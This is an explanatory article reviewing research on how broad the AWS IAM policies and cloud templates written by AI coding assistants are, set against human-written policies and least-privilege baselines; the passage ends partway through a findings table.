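# Overly permissive IAM policies written by AI coding assistants

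## What makes an IAM policy too permissive?

An identity and access management (IAM) policy is a document that specifies which operations a person or program may perform on a cloud platform, on which resources, and under what conditions. Cloud platforms, such as those run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, rent out storage, databases and computing power, which programs use by sending requests over a network. The platform checks each request against the policies that apply to the sender, then carries it out or refuses it. Engineers have traditionally written these policies by hand or picked ready-made ones from the provider's catalogue. They now also ask AI coding assistants, which use language models to propose code, to write the policy along with the software that needs it.

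An IAM policy is too permissive when it violates the principle of least privilege by allowing a program more than it needs for its work. The excess permissions do no harm while the program behaves as its developer intended, but an intruder who takes control of the program, for instance through a flaw in its code or a malicious library, can use every permission it has. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives the example of a task-management application whose five functions share one policy with six database permissions, although each function needs only one of them. The function that lists tasks can therefore also change and delete them.

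### The parts of an AWS policy

An AWS policy is a document in JSON, a common format for structured data, that contains one or more statements. Each statement has an effect (Allow or Deny), a set of actions, a set of resources and, optionally, conditions. An action is a named operation prefixed with its service. For example, s3:PutObject stores a file in S3, the AWS storage service, which keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. Statements identify resources by Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a string that gives the service, region, account and item.

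Take a small program that receives a file and saves it to a bucket. It runs on Lambda, the AWS service that runs single functions on demand, and the bucket encrypts its contents with a key from the Key Management Service (KMS). Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, use a function of this kind to explain their tool, which derives policies from source code. If the function makes plain uploads only, and leaving aside the permission to write logs, it needs two actions. An exact policy for it could look like this:

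```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:111122223333:key/EXAMPLE-KEY",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "kms:ViaService": "s3.*" } }
    }
  ]
}
```

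The first statement lets the function store objects under any name in one bucket. The second lets it obtain an encryption key, and the condition limits that permission to requests that come through S3.

According to AWS, the platform denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user, and a request succeeds only if some policy explicitly allows it. An explicit Deny overrides any Allow. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes an implicit denial, where no statement covers the request, from an explicit denial, where a Deny statement matches it. The two can look alike to a developer, but adding a permission fixes only an implicit denial.

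Engineers can attach a policy to an identity or to a resource such as a bucket. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, the resulting permissions are the union of what the two allow. A single broad policy can therefore grant access that several narrow ones were written to leave out. An organisation can set outer limits across its accounts (AWS calls these service control policies and resource control policies), which may block part of what a broad policy grants. The studies of AI-written policies mostly examine the identity's policy without these limits.

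The upload function gets its permissions through a role, a cloud identity that a program, service or person takes on temporarily. The policy shown above is a permissions policy, which is attached to the role and sets what its holder may do. The role also has a trust policy, which sets who may take on the role and here would name the Lambda service. Either policy can be too broad, so a reviewer who reads only one can miss the problem. A broad permissions policy gives the intended program more access than it needs, while a broad trust policy lets the wrong party take on the role, such as any identity in another company's account.

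### Wildcards and managed policies

Excess usually enters through an asterisk. AWS policies accept it as a wildcard in the list of actions, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta distinguish three breadths:

- A prefix wildcard such as dynamodb:Get* covers every action in one service whose name starts with those letters.
- A service-level wildcard such as s3:* covers every action in one service.
- A full wildcard, "*", covers every action in every service.

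Resources can be specified at the same levels of breadth. Resource "*" means everything in the account, a service-level pattern could cover all the tables in a database service, and a prefix pattern could cover all tables whose names start with "app-". A policy grants every action it lists on every resource it lists, so even a single action can give broad access. For example, allowing only s3:GetObject on "*" gives read access to every file in every bucket of the account, including any that hold passwords or another application's customer data.

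Some policies need an asterisk, though. The exact policy above has one after the bucket name because nobody knows the names of future uploads. Some actions also can't be limited to particular resources. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* gives no resource type for s3:ListAllMyBuckets, which lists all the buckets a caller owns. A tool that only counts asterisks will flag some policies that can't be narrowed.

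Managed policies can grant excess permissions even when the developer's own file contains no asterisk. The cloud provider writes and maintains these policies for common uses. Filieri and colleagues counted 1,473 of them on AWS, including AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess and AdministratorAccess. AWS advises developers to start with managed policies and narrow them later. The researchers say developers often skip the narrowing, or attach AdministratorAccess at the start and put off narrowing it indefinitely.

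The contents of a managed policy can also change while its name stays the same. AWS released version 185 of ReadOnlyAccess on 18 May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July. Everyone who had attached the policy received each revision automatically. Most such edits probably just keep up with new services, but Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a mistaken one. In December 2021, AWS added s3:GetObject, the permission to read stored files, to a policy meant to give its own support staff access only to metadata.

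Google Cloud and Azure have the same problem but use different terms. On both platforms, a role is a named bundle of permissions, closer to an AWS managed policy than to an AWS role. A Google Cloud administrator binds a role to a user, a group or a service account (the identity of a program) on an organisation, folder, project or single resource, and can add a condition. An Azure administrator creates a role assignment, which joins an identity, a role definition and a scope; the scope can be a whole subscription or one storage account. Typical overly broad grants are Google's Editor role on an entire project and Azure's Contributor or Owner role on an entire subscription. Researchers have measured the problem far less on these platforms. Yeboah-Duako and Datta left both out of their study because developers make the bindings through separate commands, outside the code repository, so researchers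 who collect public code cannot see them.

### Why a correct policy is hard to write

Filieri and colleagues put the number of distinct AWS actions at over 20,000, across more than 400 services. In 2025 alone, AWS added 24 services and 1,760 API operations (the individual requests that a program can send). That is too many for anyone to memorize, and a language model's training data doesn't include actions added after the data ends.

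The names are a further difficulty. A developer writes calls to a software development kit (SDK), a library that turns them into API operations, and the policy has to list actions. AWS notes that not every operation can serve as an action and that some actions match no operation. In its S3 guide, AWS adds that some permissions serve many different operations. The S3 reference is full of cases that a reasonable guess would get wrong:

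| What the program calls | Action that the policy must allow |
|---|---|
| HeadBucket (check that a bucket exists) | s3:ListBucket |
| ListBuckets | s3:ListAllMyBuckets |
| DeleteBucketCors | s3:PutBucketCORS |
| UploadPart (one piece of a large file) | s3:PutObject |

Guessed action names such as "s3:HeadBucket" or "s3:ListBuckets" look right but grant nothing. A single API call can also require several actions. AWS lists eight for CopyObject, from reading the source object to setting tags and legal holds on the copy, and which ones a program needs depends on the options it passes. AWS lists six for PutObject, but a plain upload needs only one.

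The statement must also pair the action with the right type of resource. S3 treats a bucket and the objects inside it as different resources with different ARNs, so a statement that allows s3:PutObject on the bucket's ARN, without the trailing "/*", does not permit uploads.

The encryption key in the running example is a harder case because it doesn't appear in the program's code. The function calls only PutObject. Because the bucket uses KMS encryption, S3 then requests a data key from KMS on the function's behalf, and AWS checks whether the function's role has kms:GenerateDataKey. If it doesn't, the upload fails. AWS calls this mechanism forward access sessions. The developer configured the encryption in the files that created the bucket, so neither a person nor a model can infer the KMS permission from the function alone. Such calls can form chains, and the caller needs permission for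 every link. This also happens outside storage. For example, running a query through the Redshift data service (redshift-data:ExecuteStatement) also triggers redshift:GetClusterCredentials.

Length limits also encourage the use of wildcards. A customer managed policy can hold at most 6,144 characters, not counting white space. If the author lists every action, a program that uses many services may need several policies, whereas a few wildcards fit in one.

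These difficulties can make a policy too narrow as easily as too broad. But a developer who tests the policy by running the program will only discover missing permissions, which cause an access-denied error the first time the program needs them, because unnecessary permissions cause no error. The quickest way to fix missing permissions is to use a wildcard.

### Measuring the excess

Researchers need a baseline to compare policies. Filieri and colleagues use the minimal policy, a working policy from which no action can be removed without making the program fail. To find it, they start with a policy that works, remove actions, rerun the program, and keep only the actions it needs. The result depends on which code the test runs. If a program deletes old files once a month and the test never reaches that code, the minimal policy will lack the permission to delete.

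Write G for the set of actions that a policy allows, with all wildcards expanded, and M for the set in the minimal policy. Three measures follow:

- **Overpermissioning factor:** the size of G divided by the size of M. A value of 1 means that the policy allows as many actions as the program needs, and 10 means ten times as many.
- **Coverage:** the share of M that also appears in G, that is, how much of what the program requires is present.
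- **Precision:** the share of G that also appears in M, that is, how much of what the policy grants is required.

For a single policy, the factor equals coverage divided by precision. It is not enough to judge a policy by itself, because missing and surplus actions cancel out. Suppose the upload function receives s3:PutObject and s3:GetObject. The minimal policy also has two actions, so the factor is 1, the ideal value. But coverage and precision are both 50%, and the function fails because it lacks the KMS permission.

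The table applies the measures to the upload function. It uses two counts of S3 actions, 106 from Yeboah-Duako and Datta and 180 from the S3 reference as of July 2026. The 180 include two permission-only actions that no API operation invokes directly. New features may explain part of the difference, and the counting method may explain the rest.

| Policy for the upload function | Actions allowed | Factor | Coverage | Precision |
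|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3:PutObject and kms:GenerateDataKey | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| s3:* and kms:GenerateDataKey (106 S3 actions) | 107 | 53.5 | 100% | 1.9% |
| s3:* and kms:GenerateDataKey (180 S3 actions) | 181 | 90.5 | 100% | 1.1% |
| "*" on "*" | over 20,000 | over 10,000 | 100% | under 0.01% |

The s3:* policy is worded identically in the two middle rows, but its factor rises from 53.5 to 90.5 because the asterisk matches a longer list of actions. A factor for a wildcard policy should therefore be reported with its date and the catalogue of actions used. Different catalogues alone may explain small differences between studies.

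Someone who thinks of the job as "uploading to S3" could easily write a policy that allows s3:* but leaves out the KMS action. With s3:* counted as 106 actions, this policy has a factor of 53 and a coverage of 50%, and the function fails with a permission error. A policy can therefore be far too broad and still insufficient. For its own version of the function, Filieri and colleagues' tool generates a policy that allows the six actions AWS lists for PutObject, plus the KMS action. If the function needs only two of these seven actions, the policy has a factor of 3.5 and a precision of 29%. That is some way from minimal, but much closer to it than any service-level wildcard.

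All three measures count only actions. Filieri and colleagues leave out resources and conditions because neither has a fixed list to count against. An account can hold any number of buckets, and a condition can test almost anything. As a result, the measures miss a large part of what makes a policy dangerous. Replacing the bucket name and the key in the exact policy with "*" and deleting the condition lets the function overwrite files in every bucket of the account, yet the policy's factor is still 1. Coverage can similarly overlook denied access, since a policy with every required action still fails if it names the wrong bucket.

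The measures also give every action the same weight. In the s3:* policy, s3:GetBucketTagging, which reads a bucket's labels, counts as one surplus action. s3:PutBucketPolicy, which sets who may use the bucket, and s3:PutBucketPublicAccessBlock, which controls the safeguard against public access, also count as one each. An intruder with the last two could switch off the safeguard and make the bucket's contents public. A policy with a factor of 2 can be worse than one with a factor of 50 if its few surplus actions include the power to change permissions. Some combinations of permissions let their holder gain administrator access.

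## How broad are the policies that assistants write on request?

Policies that models write on request are usually far narrower than the ready-made policies a developer might attach instead, at least by the number of actions they allow. The clearest evidence comes from Filieri and colleagues, who compared policies from their tool, IAM Policy Autopilot, with those that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote for the same programs. On average, the model's policies allowed about 1.45 times as many actions as the programs needed, while the best-fitting combinations of AWS managed policies allowed 51 times as many. However, many of the model's policies did not work, and most of the working ones came from prompts that invited or required wildcards for resources.

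### Ten small programs

The test used ten small single-script applications in Python, Go, Java and TypeScript. Filieri and colleagues deployed each application's infrastructure, gave its role only the policy under test, and ran the program. They made sure the programs failed on any error, so a refused request couldn't go unnoticed. A policy counted as sufficient if the program ran without a permission error.

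The researchers asked the model for an AWS policy "which allows me to execute this application" and included the source code in the prompt. They did not ask for least privilege, because they didn't want to give the model a harder task than writing a working policy. They used three versions of the prompt, which differed only in the instruction about resources. The last column of the table shows what each version could produce for the upload function described earlier.

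| Prompt | Instruction about resources | Possible resource entry for the upload function |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | `arn:aws:s3:::${BucketName}/*` |
| Wildcard | Fill in all placeholders, and use * where the right value is unknown | `arn:aws:s3:::*/*` |
| Star resource | Use "Resource": "*" | `*` |

The bare prompt is closest to what a developer would type without much thought. The researchers wrote the wildcard prompt after they saw the model leave placeholders in its answers, and the star-resource prompt after they saw it get resources and conditions wrong. Both additions make the policy less precise but more likely to work.

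In half of the runs, the model saw only the application's code. In the other half, it also saw unrelated files from a surrounding project, as a coding agent might if it loaded the files open in the editor. For the Java programs, these extra files came to 613 lines. The experiment repeated everything five times and produced 1,200 policies at about five US cents each. Each percentage in the table is the share of 200 policies that were sufficient.

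| Prompt | Application code only | Code plus unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 25% | 19% |
| Wildcard | 90% | 83% |
| Star resource | 90% | 88% |

Unrelated files lowered the success rate under every prompt. With the wildcard prompt, the Python version of one application ran in all five repeats when the model had seen only the application's code, but in none when it had also seen the unrelated files. The Go, Java and TypeScript versions ran every time in both settings. Results also varied under the same prompt. With the bare prompt, the model wrote a working policy for the Java version of another application in four of five attempts, for the Go version in three, for the TypeScript version in one and for the Python version in none, although all four versions make equivalent calls.

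Across all prompts, the policies allowed 96% to 97% of the actions the programs needed, and about 70% of the actions they allowed were necessary. IAM Policy Autopilot's policies were broader, allowing on average 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as needed, depending on the language. At these rates, a program that needs ten actions would be allowed 14 or 15 by the model's policy and 22 to 44 by the tool's.

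The figure of 51 for managed policies is harder to interpret. For each application, Filieri and colleagues computed the set of managed policies that covered every necessary action while allowing the fewest actions overall. A developer who picks policies by name would probably do worse. But the researchers ignored any permission that a managed policy grants only under a condition, which may have excluded some good candidates. The factor must also vary widely between applications, because the managed policies had a precision of 14%, and a policy with full coverage and that precision has a factor of only about 7. The mean of 51 is therefore a poor guide to any one application.

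### Why narrow policies failed

The model named nearly all the right actions, and Filieri and colleagues traced most of the bare prompt's low success rate to the resource and condition fields.

Under the bare prompt, the model often wrote a placeholder such as `${BucketName}` in place of the bucket's name. Sometimes the code did not contain the name. The upload function, for instance, reads it from a setting that exists only once the function is deployed. Such placeholders are normal in infrastructure templates, where a deployment tool replaces them before the policy reaches AWS. The researchers submitted the text unchanged, and the policies failed. A developer would probably notice the placeholder, fill in the name and end up with a narrower policy than either of the other prompts would give. The 25% success rate therefore applies to unedited policies.

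The wildcard prompt removed most of these failures, but the model sometimes made up a specific value where the prompt advised using an asterisk. In one case, it chose the right action for an encryption key but added a condition that tested the wrong property of the request. It also used condition keys that do not exist in AWS, such as redshift-data:DbName. An Allow statement applies only if its conditions are met, so a condition that no request can meet has the same effect as leaving the permission out.

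The third cause is the indirect permission. One of the ten applications needs kms:GenerateDataKey, which the upload function also needs but its code never mentions. Only one of the 120 policies that the model wrote for this application, across all prompts and settings, worked. When the model saw only the application code, this application accounted for every failure under the wildcard and star-resource prompts.

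An assistant that had read the template in which the developer turned on encryption might have added the missing permission. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers deliberately chose uninformative extra files. They also gave the model only one attempt, with no chance to correct the policy after an error. Both choices probably made the success rates lower than a developer working with an assistant would see. The choice of applications, however, favoured the model. An AI system had written all ten, so none used services launched after the model's training data ended, where its knowledge would have been weakest.

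All the researchers work for AWS and present a tool that competes with asking a model, so they have an interest in showing that models are unreliable. They found that the model's policies allowed fewer actions than the tool's, which is more credible because it goes against that interest. The sufficiency results call for more caution.

The more serious limitation is that the factor of 1.45 counts only actions, while two of the three prompts pushed the model towards resource wildcards. A policy that followed the star-resource prompt could have a perfect factor of 1 and still grant access to every bucket in the account. Filieri and colleagues add that such a policy is harder to narrow later because it has no resource entry to start from. The only prompt that left the model free to name specific resources produced a working policy at most a quarter of the time. No prompt in the experiment was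 shown to reliably produce policies that were narrow in both actions and resources.

### A real chatbot

Short scripts use few services and may make the task look easier than it is. In a second test, Filieri and colleagues used an open-source chatbot from AWS that answers questions using stored documents. The chatbot consists of many handlers, programs that each respond to one kind of event, such as a new file. The researchers tested 12 of them, ranging from 91 to 12,299 lines of code. For each handler, they replaced the developers' policies on the live system with a generated one, ran scenarios that exercise the handler, and searched the logs for refused requests.

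For each handler, the model received the code and the shared library files that the code imports. It wrote five policies with the bare prompt and five with the wildcard prompt. The researchers compared these with the policies that the chatbot's developers had written. They could not compute minimal policies, since they would have had to deploy and exercise the whole system again for every action they removed. The table shows six of the 12 handlers and the totals for all 12. The model's action counts are medians over the five attempts, and the last row adds up these medians.

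| Handler | Actions, developers | Actions, bare prompt | Actions, wildcard prompt | Working, bare prompt | Working, wildcard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| create-aurora-workspace | 22 | 12 | 186 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| create-opensearch-workspace | 23 | 9 | 34 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| web-crawler-batch | 84 | 17 | 188 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| langchain-req-handler | 339 | 212 | 211 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
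| upload-handler | 88 | 43 | 36 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| api-handler | 104 | 34 | 40 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All 12 handlers | 937 | 420 | 814 | 20 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

With the wildcard prompt, the model's policies allowed fewer actions than the developers' for nine of the 12 handlers. The largest exception was create-aurora-workspace, which prepares a document store in the Aurora database. The developers' policy allowed it 22 actions, while the model's policies allowed a median of 186.

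The researchers attribute such numbers to service-level wildcards. Their example is bedrock-agentcore:*, which expands to the 148 actions of AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents. They don't list the handlers that received this wildcard, but it would fit the counts well. Subtracting 148 actions reduces the count for the web crawler from 188 to 40 and the count for create-aurora-workspace from 186 to 38, close to the 34 for the handler that does the same job with OpenSearch, a search service.

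The median of 186 means that at least three of the five policies allowed at least 186 actions, so the result was not due to a single outlier. All five policies worked, so running the handler would not have revealed the unnecessary permissions.

The wildcard prompt may have made this more likely. Its advice to use an asterisk for unknown values was meant for placeholders in resource names, but the model could easily have applied it to actions too. The bare prompt gave a median of 12 actions for the same handler, and its total across the 12 handlers was about half the wildcard prompt's. But the bare prompt's policies for langchain-req-handler, which answers users' questions, allowed 212 actions, while IAM Policy Autopilot identified only 70 as necessary. The model therefore seems to grant broad permissions even without encouragement.

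The excess is concentrated in three handlers (langchain-req-handler, web-crawler-batch and create-aurora-workspace), which account for 585 of the 814 actions in the wildcard prompt's total. The other nine have medians between 3 and 40 actions. A reviewer who sampled a few of these policies at random could easily miss the ones that grant access to a whole service and conclude that the model writes narrow policies.

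The failures in api-handler show the opposite problem. This handler reads its configuration from a parameter store, and the model correctly included the action it needs, ssm:GetParameter, which IAM Policy Autopilot missed. But the model limited the action to parameters with "ConfigParameter" in their names, and the deployment tool had named the real one CFN-SharedConfig followed by random characters. The model tried to restrict the resource, as a careful engineer would, but the handler failed in four of five attempts because the real name existed only in the deployed system.

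Allowing fewer actions than the developers did is a modest standard, because the developers' policies may include permissions for code that the test scenarios never reached, and people often write policies that are too broad. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 1,293 functions in 789 real AWS applications and, according to Filieri and colleagues, found that excess permissions were systemic and worst where policies used wildcards.

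A student project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared model-written and developer-written policies more directly. Sherman's *Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications* measured excess permissions and the potential for privilege escalation in both. The poster abstract mentions trade-offs between security and functionality, as well as common vulnerabilities in the generated policies. It gives no rates, sample size or model names, and it doesn't show which policies were broader.

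### Policies written from a description

The model in these tests could read the program that needed the permissions, but an administrator can often only describe who should have access to what. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, tested how much the form of that description matters. They used GPT-4, a much older model from OpenAI, and gave it no examples.

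Researchers collected 47 AWS policies, 40 of them from user forums, and had a software engineer describe each one in two ways. The coarse description was in loose English, such as "Requests by Alice to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed." The fine-grained description used a fixed syntax, such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/". GPT-4 then wrote a policy from each description, and the researchers compared it with the original.

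For the comparison they used a solver, a program that translates both policies into logical formulas and searches for a request on which they differ. Write P for the set of requests that the original policy allows and Q for the set that the generated one allows. Four results are possible:

- Neither set contains a request that the other lacks, so the policies are equivalent.
- Q contains all of P and more, so the generated policy is more permissive.
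- P contains all of Q and more, so the generated policy is less permissive.
- Each set contains a request that the other lacks, so the policies are incomparable.

Unlike the overpermissioning factor, this method takes resources and conditions into account. It classifies a policy with the right actions on the wrong bucket as incomparable.

Most of the policies from coarse descriptions were incomparable with the originals. The researchers read them and found them too broad, which they attributed to the imprecise descriptions. The sentence about Alice, for example, doesn't name the bucket, and "read" could mean fetching a file or also listing the bucket's contents. The fine-grained descriptions specify these details, and with them GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

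The researchers also tried a third kind of prompt, a list of individual requests to allow or deny. GPT-4 wrote 100 policies from such lists, and on average the policies decided 83.82% of the requests correctly. Each list contained 30 to 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to deny. At the midpoint of both ranges, a policy that allowed everything would decide about 88% correctly, so the score is not evidence that the policies were narrow. It also suggests that the policies denied some requests they should have allowed, since wrongly allowed requests alone could hardly account for a 16% error rate.

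A larger study from the same university, the Stevens Institute of Technology, avoided the problem of vague descriptions. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, gave each model an existing AWS policy and asked for an explanation complete enough for someone else to rebuild the policy. The same model, in a new session without the original, then wrote a policy from the explanation. A solver checked whether the two policies allowed exactly the same requests. The researchers tested 580 policies, which they derived from 41 originals by making systematic changes.

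Models that answer directly rebuilt an equivalent policy in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, reportedly did so in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, with xAI's Grok 3 at the top. Elsewhere, the researchers report a low of 36.0% and single out Claude as weak, so the higher range seems to leave out at least one reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4, a later version, did better on a smaller set, correctly rebuilding 36 of the 41 original policies.

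Equivalence is a strict test, because a single request on which the policies differ counts as a failure, and the rates don't show whether the rebuilt policies were too broad or too narrow. The researchers describe two kinds of error that widen access but don't count them. In one, a policy captures the general intent but misses a boundary. A model asked to give developers read access to project files might allow everything that matches "project-*" instead of "project-data/*". In the other, a model generalises from examples. Given a request about the buckets for logs and backups, it writes a policy for any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name. Neither error adds an action, so counting actions wouldn't detect either one.

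In practice, the error rates are probably higher than in this test, because a developer's request is rarely as complete as an explanation that a model wrote to rebuild the policy from. The models also could not reliably check their own work. Vatsa and colleagues showed each model a policy and asked it to predict the outcome of 20 requests, half of them allowed and half denied. The reasoning models answered 59.1% to 67.9% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the explanations they wrote for the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, with similarity scores of 90.7% to 96.0%. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a policy does what the explanation describes.

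### Tests of newer models

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published test of AWS policies written by a model released since the middle of the year. The nearest evidence comes from tests of Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego, languages in which developers write access rules for their own applications, such as which user may open which document. The results show how often models leave out a restriction. They don't show whether a newer model would still use an asterisk to grant every action in an AWS service, because these rules don't use AWS's list of actions.

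*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing Rego rules in a single attempt often left out required conditions. Ownership conditions, such as limiting access to the owner of a record, were missing from 60% of the policies that needed them, and status conditions were missing from 44% of those that needed them. A typical error allowed access to any user with the nurse role instead of only "the assigned nurse". Policies with these omissions are all too permissive, and most would pass a syntax check. The mistake resembles leaving out a condition or a resource limit in an AWS policy.

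*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, on 200 requirements in plain English. For each one, the model also received the correct list of user types, actions and resources. Its Cedar policies allowed exactly the right requests in 132 cases (66%). Comparing this with Grok 3's 93.7% on AWS policies would not show which model is better, because Grok 3 worked from its own exhaustive explanation of a policy, while GPT-6-Luna worked from an organisation's description of what it wanted.

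GPT-6-Luna did much worse on the requirements of a medical records system when it also had to define the actions and resources itself. It chose broad actions and generic resources, which could express most of the 208 test requests but blurred the distinctions between them. The resulting policy correctly decided only 51 of the 189 requests that fit its definitions.

Both results come from researchers who used the unaided model as a baseline for their own system. As with the AWS comparison, this gives them a reason to prefer a weak baseline.

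*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models more help. Its system collects relevant code, comments and documentation from a software project, has a model write the policy, and sends any errors from the policy language's validator back to the model for repair. The researchers tested it on 228 real projects with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Models from other companies wrote the test requests and expected answers. Claude Sonnet 5's policies agreed with the expected answers in more than 98% of tests for OpenFGA and 83% to 87% for Cedar. For Rego, agreement across both models was 76% to 80%. The scores don't distinguish requests that a policy wrongly allowed from those it wrongly refused, and some expected answers were wrong. In a manual check of 390 tests, the researchers confirmed 91.5% to 96.9% as correct.

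On 12 projects, policies written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with 63.8% of the expected answers when the model had only the code, and with 91.9% when it also had the comments and documentation. The improvement came mainly from leaving out fewer rules. In the AWS experiment, however, extra files made the policies less likely to work. Those files had nothing to do with permissions, whereas the comments and documentation described who should have access to what.

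## Are assistants' cloud templates more permissive than those engineers write?

An assistant often writes the IAM policy as part of an infrastructure-as-code template, a file that a tool uses to create the storage, networks, databases and roles an application needs. Two common formats are Terraform, which works with many cloud platforms, and CloudFormation, which AWS developed for its own platform. An exact policy should be easier to write as part of a whole template, because the assistant itself names the storage bucket and turns on the encryption that the policy has to allow for.

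Templates written by models break more security rules than human-written templates of similar size. In the main study to compare them, the models' templates broke about 3.5 times as many rules per resource. But the rules cover many areas, including logging and backups, and the study doesn't show whether the models' IAM policies are broader than those engineers write.

### A benchmark with a human baseline

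*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) presents GenIaC-SecBench, a set of 100 deployment tasks described in plain English. Sixty are simple tasks that involve one service, and 40 are complex tasks that combine networks, identities, data and monitoring. The tasks cover AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs on any platform. Nine models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested in 12 configurations, three of which repeated a model with a different reasoning setting. Each configuration wrote one template per task. The standing instructions asked for production-ready code from a "senior cloud infrastructure engineer" and didn't mention security. The models completed 1,196 of the 1,200 templates. The other four, all for complex tasks, exceeded the maximum output length.

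Shaw ran three policy linters, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on every template. A linter reports a finding wherever a template breaks one of its rules. Together they reported 38,803 findings. Shaw also ran them on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories, using the same settings. Without this baseline, a high count could mean that the models write insecure templates, that they write longer ones, or that the linters flag almost everything.

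Longer templates have more opportunities to break a rule, so Shaw divided the findings by the number of resources each template declares, such as buckets, roles and subnets. This doesn't fully remove the effect of size. In the human-written templates, the rate falls from 4.51 findings per resource in templates with one resource to 1.10 in those with twenty or more. One likely reason is that large templates contain many minor resources, such as network routes, for which the linters have few rules.

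The models' templates also differed in size from the human ones, which declared 5.31 resources on average. The models' templates declared about three for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of 4.00 findings per resource on simple tasks and 0.68 on complex ones, against 1.00 for the human templates, so whether it appeared better or worse than engineers depended on the task. Shaw therefore compared templates only with others that declare a similar number of resources.

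| Resources in the template | Findings per resource, models' templates relative to human ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Across all sizes, the 12 configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate, but these figures depend heavily on the smallest files. Only the one-resource files have a ratio above 2.4, so if the pooled ratio of 3.50 is a weighted average of the ratios in the table, those files must carry at least 44% of the weight. For a template with several resources, "about twice the human rate" is a better summary.

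The ratio for one-resource files may be too high, because the program that counted resources did not work equally well on every format. It found an average of 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation templates, although a valid CloudFormation template needs at least one. It found about seven in the human files written in JSON and YAML, the two formats that CloudFormation uses. Undercounting puts a template in too small a size group and inflates its findings per resource. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason and considers the count most reliable for Terraform, which accounts for 836 of the 1,196 templates. But the paper gives no size-matched ratio for Terraform alone, which would show how much of the 4.9 comes from miscounting.

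The human templates are also an imperfect control. Engineers didn't write them for the same 100 tasks, and many are curated examples rather than files from a running system. Such examples may be deliberately minimal, and Shaw does not claim to know which way this biases the comparison. One of the tested models also wrote the tasks.

Changing the model or its settings made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.2% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks when Shaw turned on extended thinking, its reasoning mode. Telling it to think step by step had no measurable effect. Even with extended thinking, the model used a median of only 29 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning on a simple task.

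### Requests for insecure settings

Many of the tasks were requests for something insecure. One was for a server with "a public IP and open SSH port", which would expose its remote login to the internet. If a model complies, the resulting findings show that it followed the request, not what it would have chosen by itself. In the first version of the paper, Shaw wrote that the tasks specified only what the system should do. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, examined the published data and found that most of the tasks also specified a security setting. Shaw confirmed this and reclassified the tasks. The table gives the size-matched ratios under both researchers' classifications.

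| What the task specifies | Tasks (Shaw) | Ratio (Shaw) | Tasks (Chauhan) | Ratio (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
| A protective setting | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| Function only | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |
| All tasks | 100 | 3.50 | 100 | 3.50 |

The insecure requests do not explain the whole gap. Without them, every configuration still had 2.40 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates under Shaw's classification, and 2.48 to 4.21 times as many under Chauhan's.

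Tasks that specify only function matter most for judging what models do by default, but the evidence from them is weak. The ratio is 4.01 or 2.50, depending on which of the two researchers classified the tasks. They agreed on 75 of the 100 tasks, and only 10 to 15 were classified as function-only, so reclassifying a few changes the ratio. Shaw therefore makes no claim about the models' defaults and recommends building a larger set of function-only tasks.

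Other experiments confirm that the wording of the request greatly affects scanner findings. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) gave seven models 17 AWS tasks, with three levels of security detail in the prompts. When the prompt didn't mention security, 4 of Claude Opus 4's 134 templates passed Trivy's checks for problems of medium or higher severity. When the prompt listed the rules and the settings that would satisfy them, 124 of 134 passed.

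A general request for secure code helps much less. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), models received 89 scenarios designed around vulnerabilities, and only 7% of their scripts were secure. With an explicit instruction to write secure code, GPT's share rose to 17% and Gemini's reached 8%. The models seem able to write many of the settings that the linters check for, but they usually omit them unless the developer names them.

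### What the findings say about IAM

Shaw sorted the findings into categories based on the CIS Benchmarks, a widely used set of security recommendations. Most didn't fit any of the categories.

| Category | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | 4,554 | 11.7% |
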